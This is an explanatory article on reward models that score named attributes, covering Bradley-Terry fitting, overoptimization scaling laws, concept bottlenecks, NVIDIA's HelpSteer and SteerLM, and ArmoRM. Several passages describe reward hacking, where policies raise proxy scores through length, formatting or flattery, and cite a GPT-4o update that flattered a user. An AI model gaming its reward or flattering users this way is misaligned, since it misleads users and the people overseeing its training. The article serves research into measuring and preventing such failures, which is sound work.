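# Reward models built from named attributes and concept bottlenecks

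## Reward models and attribute scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use the number to rank responses, or to train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. The reward model learns from people's judgments of which responses are better, so the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT.

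Most reward models return a single number. Others first score several named properties of the response, called attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity or safety, and then use a combination rule to turn those scores into the reward. A developer could then see that a response scored higher because it was long rather than because it was correct, and could reduce the weight on length. Whether this works depends on what the attribute scores actually measure, and on whether they still measure it after a policy has been trained to raise them.

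### From preferences to a reward

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that annotators compare responses because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The chosen response is only the better of the two, and sometimes both are wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns these choices into a scale. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

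P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ equals 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and about 0.95 when it is higher by 3. To fit the rewards, developers usually take a pretrained language model, add a linear layer that turns its final hidden state into one number, and minimize −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons.

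This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 4.08 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models, notes that getting a calibrated probability from a reward model may require a further step to convert the score.

The fit also pools everyone who supplied labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats reward learning as a kind of aggregation, in which one function approximates the choices of a whole population. Suppose 61% of raters prefer A because they care about accuracy and 39% prefer B because they like detail. The fitted difference in reward is about 0.45, the same as if every rater leaned slightly towards A. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of models with a single reward output in *Reward Basis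 Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, and split each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal part.

### From a reward to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. The policy itself does not change. Fine-tuning on selected responses, also called rejection sampling, goes further: developers sample perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the policy to imitate them. Reinforcement learning updates the policy over many rounds, raising the probability of responses that score well, and usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

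maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are identical.

The policy that maximizes this expression produces each response with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so small differences in reward can become large differences in behavior. If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.46, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters would prefer the higher-scoring one about 61% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces that response about a hundred times as often as the other.

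KL divergence is also a rough measure of optimization pressure, or how strongly the procedure selects for high reward. For best-of-N, the standard formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Optimization pressure matters because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without the improvement that the reward should track. (Some authors use the term only when the true objective gets worse.) According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), high reward and real quality go together early in training. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length, flattery or formatting can dominate the score. Lambert's example of flattery is an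 April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model told a user who felt like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Preference data that overvalue supportive answers can reinforce this behavior.

The standard measurement of the effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As best-of-N or reinforcement learning drove the proxy's score up, the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Under best-of-N, the large model's score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. This score peaks at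 d = a/(2b). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though they caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Adding preference data increases true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than roughly √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They then trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the best achievable gain and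 log M explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is hard to determine. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse. The upper bound holds however the reward is fitted to the comparisons, so splitting the reward into attributes cannot raise it by itself. Any improvement beyond the bound would have to come from the extra information in attribute labels, which the theorem does not cover.

### Splitting the reward into attributes

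Many datasets contain ratings from 1 to 5 that developers convert into pairs before training. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that this discards information about why a response is good, since a pair with ratings 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair with ratings 2 and 3. Reducing the reward to a single number loses more information, because a correct response and a merely long one can receive the same score. In their example, 40% of a score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. Developers who could see this split would suspect a bias towards verbosity, and if they could also change it, they could base the score on helpfulness alone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built a reward model called ArmoRM to let developers do both.

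Opaque scores can hide stranger biases than one toward length. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Models with similar training ranked the tokens very differently. The study also found systematically low scores for words that name identity groups, including Black people and Jews, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. ArmoRM was one of the ten, so a model with named attributes still needs this sort of audit.

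The general form of an attribute-based reward is

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x, y)

where cₖ(x, y) is the score for attribute k and wₖ(x) is its weight. The part of the network that outputs one of these scores is an attribute head. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and the difference between two responses becomes a sum of terms wₖ(x) · (cₖ(x, A) − cₖ(x, B)), one for each attribute. Those terms are the explanation that the decomposition offers for a preference.

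The weights in the formula can depend on the prompt but not on the response. Otherwise, one could write almost any reward in this form by giving a single attribute the weight r/c and the rest zero, and the equation would constrain nothing. The weights are also hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the scores, because doubling an attribute's scores and halving its weight leaves every reward unchanged.

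This example uses invented scores for three attributes. Response A is short and accurate. Response B is slightly more helpful but less accurate and much longer.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Weight × (A − B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.18 |
| Correctness | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | +0.24 |
| Verbosity | −0.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | +0.40 |
| Total reward | | 4.08 | 3.62 | +0.46 |

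The model prefers A with probability σ(0.46), or about 0.61. The last column shows that helpfulness and correctness nearly cancel, and that most of A's lead comes from the penalty on verbosity. Changing the verbosity weight from −0.2 to +0.2 makes the totals 4.68 for A and 5.02 for B, so B wins with probability 0.58. A and B tie at a weight of 0.03. Training would magnify the switch. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both equally often, the optimal policy would write A a hundred times as often as B under the original weight, and B thirty times as often as A under the new one.

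### Concept bottlenecks and the choices behind a reward

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied the same structure in image classification, using networks that first predict human-specified concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. One network graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that value, and the grade updates. In simulations of such corrections, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. An attribute-based reward model has the same structure, with attributes as the concepts and the reward as the label. The match is especially close for the linear version that *Are Concept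 Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes, in which the label is a linear function of the concepts. On the x-rays, though, Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when the final step was linear, and they could not explain why.

The builder of such a reward model has to decide who names the attributes. ArmoRM takes its 19 attributes from eight existing datasets. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, picked ten for CB-RM. A property that nobody names cannot appear in the explanation. If raters care about it anyway, fitting the weights to their preferences may assign its effect to whichever named attribute tends to accompany it.

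Attribute labels can come from paid human annotators or from a language model. Laguna and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o, so their labels for attributes such as honesty and readability are that one model's judgments. The labels can be ratings, which an attribute head learns by regression, or comparisons on one attribute at a time, which suit the Bradley-Terry loss. *LexReward* (2026), a system for Chinese legal text, derives comparisons from rubrics (written lists of criteria) because responses of different quality often received the same rubric score. It trains one Bradley-Terry model for each of three dimensions, then merges their parameters into one model. Models seem to learn somewhat different things from ratings and comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports training one design on 19-attribute ratings and, separately, on overall preferences. Training on preferences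 did more to improve judgments of which of two responses is better, while training on ratings supported a broader assessment of quality.

A developer can then set fixed weights by hand, fit them to preference data, or train a gate, a small network that chooses the weights for each prompt. The ArmoRM paper argues that fixed weights are too rigid, since safety should count for a lot when a prompt could draw out a dangerous answer and for little when the prompt is a math question. With a gate, however, an attribute's weight changes from prompt to prompt, so a developer can't reduce its influence by lowering a single number. ArmoRM's gate can't output negative weights, so the model needs a separate correction for verbosity, whereas CB-RM's weights can be negative.

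In ArmoRM and CB-RM, the reward is only the weighted sum of the attribute scores, so on paper no other information can reach it. A designer who suspects that the list of attributes is incomplete could add an unnamed term, which might improve accuracy. Koh and colleagues describe the drawback of doing this in image models. With a side channel from the input to the label, correcting a concept no longer has a clean effect, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept.

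### Three senses of faithfulness

People who call an attribute-based reward model faithful, or interpretable, can mean quite different things:

- **Exact arithmetic:** the reward really is the stated combination of the attribute scores.
- **Attribute validity:** each score tracks the property it is named after.
- **Validity under optimization:** the arithmetic and the scores both still hold on the responses that a trained policy produces.

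The weighted attribute scores add up to the total reward by construction, and anyone can check the sum, but this doesn't show that each score measures what its label says. Suppose the head labeled "correctness" in the example actually responds to a confident tone. Response A's 3.8 is then a score for tone, even though the total is still 4.08. A developer who raised the weight on "correctness" would get more confident prose.

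This can happen without anyone making a mistake. When a network learns its attribute scores and its final output together, anything in a score that helps predict the output lowers the training loss, whether or not it belongs to the named attribute. Researchers call the presence of this extra information in the scores "leakage". Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray network with very little weight (0.01) on concept accuracy relative to grade accuracy. Its predictions still passed entirely through the ten concept scores, but replacing those scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse, so the later part of the network relied on something other than the concepts as radiologists understand them.

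Papers disagree about how much this should worry people. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the common argument that the concepts should explain the prediction well because all the information passes through them. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the images and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A score can agree with its labels on test images and still rest on the wrong part of the picture. The common argument shows only that the prediction is computed exactly from the concept scores, so showing that each score measures its named attribute takes separate evidence.

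Developers can easily collect part of that evidence by comparing each score with fresh labels on examples held out of training. Koh and colleagues did this and found low error on most concepts. But the comparison is only as good as the labels. If a judge model mistakes a confident tone for correctness, an attribute head that matches the judge perfectly will make the same mistake.

Held-out examples resemble the training data, but a policy's responses may stop doing so. Koh and colleagues tested a similar shift with bird photographs. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, and at test time they shuffled the backgrounds. Concept networks misidentified about 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. But their concept scores were wrong about 7% of the time, roughly double the rate on ordinary bird photographs. The shift caused by training a policy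 is likely to produce more scoring errors, because the policy gets more reward for responses that the attribute heads overrate, whereas nobody chose the shuffled backgrounds to fool the concept scores.

Random error alone is enough to make high scores misleading. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the same calculation applies to a single attribute score. If true correctness varies across responses with variance 1 and the head's error has variance 0.5, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 2 points above average in correctness, and error accounts for the other point. True quality still rises with the score here, but more slowly. The declines in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore involve something else, such as noise with a different distribution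 or features that the proxy systematically overrates. Distinguishing these causes for a given attribute requires new labels on the trained policy's responses at several levels of optimization pressure.

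## HelpSteer and fixed attribute weights

The simplest combination rule gives each attribute one weight and applies it to every prompt. NVIDIA built reward models of this kind in 2024 and published both the weights and the human ratings behind the scores. The work grew out of *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which trained a language model to write at requested levels of quality, humor or toxicity, using ratings from Open Assistant, a public dataset built by volunteers. NVIDIA then paid for its own ratings and released them as HelpSteer in November 2023 and HelpSteer2 in June 2024. It trained its five-attribute reward models on HelpSteer2. Four months later, its researchers returned to a single score, which did slightly better on the main benchmark and needed no weights.

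### Five ratings for each response

In the first *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first three measure quality, so a 4 is always good. Complexity and verbosity describe the response without measuring its quality. A 4 for complexity means an expert could have written the response, and a 4 for verbosity means it is long for what the prompt asked.

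An example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows that two equally correct answers can get different ratings for helpfulness and verbosity. The prompt asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 0 for verbosity. A full sentence with the same content also gets 4 for correctness, but 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

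HelpSteer has 37,120 responses, each rated by one annotator. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States and had at least three of them rate each response. They added two more when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The average was 3.41 raters per response, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

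They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Attribute | Rater agreement (HelpSteer2) | Correlation with helpfulness (HelpSteer) | Correlation with helpfulness (HelpSteer2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
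| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed best. It reached 0.791 once they dropped the prompts where raters still differed by more than 2 points. This improvement is partly a result of selection, since the team discarded about half of all annotations. Two new raters would probably agree less than the figures in the table. Agreement on coherence was low partly because the average response scored 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for raters to agree about.

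### Training the attribute heads

The SteerLM predictor was a language model that wrote out its scores as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0". For HelpSteer, the team switched to regression because it worked better. In the HelpSteer2 reward models, the final linear layer outputs five numbers, one for each attribute, instead of a single reward. Training minimizes the squared error

Σₖ (cₖ(x, y) − aₖ)²

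where aₖ is the human rating for attribute k. All five attribute heads read the same hidden state and differ only in this last layer. Nothing in the loss stops the correctness head from relying on the same features as the helpfulness head.

Regression gives the scores a fixed scale. A predicted helpfulness of 3 should mean "mostly helpful" on any prompt, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward is only comparable between responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore filter training data by keeping only responses that score above 3.

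The standard test at the time was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher, and the overall score is the average over four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Among the models trained on HelpSteer2, the one built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B scored 92.0%, the highest on the leaderboard in June 2024, and the one built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8%. The same Llama model trained on the original HelpSteer ratings scored only 66.1%. Both datasets have the same five attributes, so having named attributes wasn't enough for a high score. The prompts and responses changed too, but Wang and colleagues attribute much of HelpSteer2's success to cleaner ratings.

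NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives another reason for the result. It claims that regression on several attributes separates real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length better than pairwise training does. The idea is that a model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse it with quality. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that response length has a correlation of just 0.08 with helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so even a model with only a helpfulness head would have learned little preference for long responses.

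### Weights chosen by search

HelpSteer2 combines the five scores into one reward using these weights. The last column is each 70B weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings, which roughly shows how much each attribute affects the reward.

| Attribute | Weight, 340B model | Weight, 70B model | Standard deviation of ratings | 70B weight × standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
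| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

(The paper prints the 340B helpfulness weight as "0, 3". This is almost certainly a slip for 0.3, because otherwise the list has one entry too many.)

Both models penalize verbosity, even though raters found verbose responses very slightly more helpful on average. The penalty came from a search for the weights that did best on RewardBench. This search takes little compute because the heads score each response only once. A developer can then try any number of weightings without retraining and count how often the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.

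A developer could instead set the weights from their own values, for example by deciding that one extra point of correctness is worth two extra points of verbosity, and accept whatever benchmark score results. The search chooses the weights that give the best benchmark score. A weight of −0.40 on verbosity therefore means that, with these heads, subtracting some verbosity helped to pick the responses marked as preferred in RewardBench. It doesn't show whether anyone at NVIDIA thinks answers should be shorter.

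The verbosity weight could be negative for at least three reasons. RewardBench's chosen responses might be more concise than the rejected ones. The other heads might overrate long responses, and the penalty corrects for this. Or verbosity might stand in for an attribute that has no head. Safety is the obvious candidate. The safety category makes up a quarter of the overall score and mostly tests whether the model scores a refusal above an answer that complies with an unsafe request. Annotators marked responses as safe or unsafe, but the reward models have no safety head. Refusals tend to be short, so a penalty on verbosity may help on those pairs. Comparing the best weights for each category would test this.

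In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out that some of the benchmark's Chat-Hard labels come from GPT-4. Their best model was within about 2 points of a leading competitor on the human-labeled parts of that category, but 11 to 19 points behind on the GPT-4-labeled parts. Weights tuned on the benchmark's pairs therefore partly reflect GPT-4's preferences. Tuning and testing on the same pairs also inflates the reported accuracy, though probably not by much with only five weights and almost 3,000 pairs.

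The HelpSteer2 team used a different rule to train policies: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose these weights on RewardBench prompts too. The rule leaves out complexity and verbosity, so the published length penalty played no part in policy training. After 64 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, average response length had barely changed, from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. But the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When they used helpfulness ratings alone to pick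 the chosen response, DPO raised the TruthfulQA score to 0.632. A large weight on a head called "correctness" therefore doesn't guarantee truthful answers.

### Helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same score

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, which makes it difficult to weight them separately. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the responses, since accuracy decides which responses are helpful when nearly all of them are coherent. The definitions also overlap. Under the guidelines, a fully correct response must include all necessary details and complete the task, which usually makes it helpful.

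Rater error probably adds to the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. If raters' errors on the two attributes were unrelated, they would weaken the correlation, and with agreement of about 0.79 on each attribute, the averages of three raters could correlate at no more than roughly 0.92. The observed correlation is higher, which suggests that raters who overrate a response on one attribute tend to overrate it on the other, as happens with many kinds of human ratings.

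The first HelpSteer dataset had a milder version of the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that a regression on the other four attributes explains 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and they present this as evidence that the four attributes account for helpfulness comprehensively. But correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add 0.3 percentage points.

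Suppose a developer wants to estimate separate weights for helpfulness and correctness by regressing some overall judgment of quality on both. Rescale each attribute to have a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Compared with uncorrelated attributes, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²) = 1 / (1 − 0.943²) ≈ 9.0

The standard errors are three times as large, so the developer needs nine times as much data to get the same precision. The sum of the two weights is easy to estimate because the attributes usually rise and fall together, but it is hard to estimate how that sum is split between them. The standard error of the difference between the weights is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times that of their sum, or almost six times as large.

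Even if the weights were known exactly, shifting weight between helpfulness and correctness would have little effect, because the gap between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. Moving 0.3 from helpfulness to correctness in the 70B weights, which makes them 0.35 and 1.10, changes a typical response's reward by 0.3 × 0.43 ≈ 0.13. The combined contribution of the two attributes has a standard deviation of 1.8. If the ratings were normally distributed, this shift would change the winner in about 2% of random pairs, counting only these two attributes. Switching from helpfulness alone to correctness alone would change the winner in about 11%.

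On RewardBench, 2% is around 60 pairs, and some of those changes would be improvements and others mistakes, so a search could not easily distinguish such weightings. This may be why the helpfulness weight in the 340B model is less than half of that in the 70B model, while the other four weights are similar. The larger model's heads may also be better at some attributes than others. If the weights measured how much correctness matters relative to helpfulness, the ratio of those two weights should be roughly the same in two models trained on the same ratings and tuned on the same benchmark.

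A developer may still care most about responses that score high on one attribute and low on the other, such as a persuasive answer with a serious factual error. The ratings contain few such responses, so the heads have little training data for telling the attributes apart in these cases.

### Requesting an attribute value

SteerLM uses attribute scores without combining them into a reward at all. The method has four steps:

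1. Train a model to predict attribute scores from human ratings.
2. Use it to score other datasets, including about 349,000 conversations that had no attribute ratings.
3. Fine-tune a language model to write each response, given the prompt and that response's scores.
4. Sample new responses while requesting the highest quality, score them, and fine-tune again on the results.

Bad responses stay in the training data, labeled as bad. After training, the user includes the desired scores with the prompt, for example quality 9 and humor 0 on SteerLM's scale from 0 to 9.

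Dong and colleagues tested the effect of the labels by having GPT-4 grade each model's answers to 80 prompts and comparing the total with ChatGPT-3.5's. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without attribute labels scored 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%, and the full method reached 104.2%. Predicted labels worked better than human ones, perhaps because the predictor smooths out differences between annotators.

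Users could also steer the model, to varying degrees. Raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the average score from a toxicity classifier from 0.063 to 0.104. In the HelpSteer experiments, raising verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising complexity only moved the reading level from school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

A later version of the method, SteerLM 2.0, makes it easier to compare a request with a reward. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to define the ideal model for a set of requested values a:

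P(y | x, a) ∝ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y)

Here P(y | x) is an ordinary fine-tuned model, and P(a | x, y) is the probability that response y has the requested attribute values. The optimal policy in reinforcement learning has the same form, with exp(r(x, y)/β) in place of P(a | x, y). Requesting attribute values is therefore like training on a reward of log P(a | x, y), which is highest when the response matches the request.

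Requesting a specific score suits attributes that have a right amount, such as verbosity and complexity, while a positive weight in a weighted sum suits attributes where more is always better. A negative weight on verbosity always favors shorter responses. With a weight of −0.4 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy favors a response with verbosity 1 over an otherwise equal and equally likely response with verbosity 2 by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and it favors 0 over 1 by the same factor. When a user requests verbosity 2, the ideal model in SteerLM 2.0 favors responses near that score. The formula that SteerLM 2.0 uses for P(a | x, y) has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points around a predicted score of 2. With a normal distribution of that width, the ideal model favors a response at 2 over one at either 1 or 3 by a factor of about 23.

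The two methods also give control to different people. A user can request a new value with every prompt, while a developer who changes the reward weights must retrain the policy, unless they only use the reward to choose among sampled responses.

Requests still depend on attribute scores that measure what their names suggest, and on training data that cover the requested combination. Few responses are rated high on helpfulness and low on correctness, so the model has few examples to learn that combination from. Wang and colleagues warn that it may do worse on combinations that are rare in HelpSteer2. The best settings can also change with the data. The HelpSteer model worked with complexity and verbosity both set to 4, but HelpSteer2's responses were about three times as long as HelpSteer's, and settings of 2 gave better results for the model trained on them.

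An experiment in the HelpSteer paper suggests which attributes the model could control separately. Wang and colleagues retrained the model five times, leaving out a different attribute each time. As expected, leaving out verbosity shortened responses the most, and leaving out complexity lowered the reading level the most. But the TruthfulQA score fell further without verbosity (from 0.561 to 0.522) than without correctness (to 0.547). Their measure of coherence was also worse when they left out verbosity than when they left out coherence. They trained only one model for each condition, so some of this may be chance, but it is some evidence that the model could not control correctness and coherence separately.

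SteerLM's ordinary fine-tuning has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. DPO did not have this problem. That version of SteerLM used data collected differently from the original's, so the result may not apply to NVIDIA's models. SteerLM is still one of the baselines in *Steerable by Design* (2026), which fine-tunes a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with SteerLM-style labels for the comparison.

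### The return to a single score

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra attributes helped the reward model. They trained one model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The five-attribute model scored 92.4% on RewardBench and the helpfulness model scored 93.0%. The 0.6-point gap could easily be noise, so it doesn't show that the other attributes do harm. But the result is evidence against the idea that a verbosity head makes these models accurate. Wang and colleagues also note that a single score removes any conflict between objectives and the need to choose weights, but provides less information about each response.

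They also released a new set of labels. The HelpSteer2 annotators had compared the two responses to each prompt, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", as well as rating them. Comparisons capture differences that ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The best reward model started from the helpfulness regression model and then trained on these comparisons with the loss

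−m · log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference. This scored 93.7%. Extrapolating the network's parameters further in the direction that this training had moved them raised the score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 models on October 1, 2024. Only one of the five attributes, helpfulness, contributed to this model, and only as a starting point.

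Unlike the searched weights, the comparison guidelines give an explicit order of priorities. Annotators were to put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to choose the shorter response if everything else was equal. This order is a statement of values, but because it is part of the instructions to annotators, a developer who disagrees with it needs new labels, whereas changing a weight takes seconds.

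The single score is also harder to interpret. On RewardBench responses, the best model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Training a policy on this model's rewards with REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the policy's score from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, which GPT-4 judges. Average response length grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text is useful, because the policy also improved on a benchmark that corrects for length. The reward can't be broken down to show how much of the gain came from length.

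Later releases moved further from fixed attributes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) provides human preferences across more kinds of task and more languages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, trained partly on HelpSteer3 data, that writes out its reasoning before judging. The paper justifies the switch from Bradley-Terry models on the grounds that generative reward models generalize better and so reduce the risk of reward hacking.

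*RLBFF* (2025) returned to named criteria in another form. Its reward model reads a principle, written in words, along with the prompt and response, and predicts whether the response satisfies it. The reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No). A developer can write a new principle without training a new head, but still has to decide which principle applies. For the evaluation, the researchers picked the principle that best described each part of the benchmark, so here too the benchmark shaped the choice of what to reward. *CDR-Bench* (2026) uses the five original attributes as a rubric for a language model to score responses, with the HelpSteer2 definitions and 0 to 4 scale.

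The five-attribute models' high rank on RewardBench in 2024 is weak evidence of how they would compare with current reward models. By October 2024, several models had passed the 340B model's score of 92.0%, including a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 93.8%. The Nemotron 3 Nano team evaluated its reward model on two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

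## ArmoRM and learned gating

ArmoRM uses a different set of weights for each prompt, whereas NVIDIA's weights are the same for a math question as for a request for dangerous instructions. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, are a different group from the Wang and colleagues behind HelpSteer. With 8 billion parameters, ArmoRM came within half a point of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. It did less well on other benchmarks, and there is still little evidence about whether its 19 attribute heads measure what their names suggest.

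### Nineteen heads on a frozen model

Wang and colleagues started with an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B. They removed its final layer and froze the rest, so later training could not change it. For each prompt and response, this frozen backbone produces a hidden state h(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. Each attribute head is a linear function of those numbers:

cₖ(x, y) = uₖ · h(x, y)

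where uₖ is head k's own list of 4,096 weights. The heads learn from ratings in eight datasets.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Attribute heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
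| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own (shares UltraFeedback's instruction following) |

The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. Most examples have ratings from only one dataset, and the training loss ignores the missing ratings. With the backbone frozen, training amounts to 19 separate linear regressions, which ran on a CPU.

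This design blocks one route for leakage. In the x-ray network that Koh and colleagues trained, the concept scores could absorb extra information because the network learned them together with the final grade. ArmoRM's heads learn only from ratings, and later training doesn't change them. But the heads can only use what is in the backbone's hidden state. The backbone learned to predict overall preferences, so that state may contain little information about an attribute that didn't help with those predictions. If it barely distinguishes honest answers from confident ones, a linear head for honesty can't do much better. The regression will then rely on whatever features usually accompany a high honesty rating.

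Some of the names are also less informative than they seem. Four of the 19 heads predict overall scores, so a large weight on one of them doesn't explain why a response is good. Helpfulness appears twice because 200 people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, using different rubrics, and Wang and colleagues kept such pairs separate. The truthfulness and honesty heads are trained to predict GPT-4's ratings of those properties.

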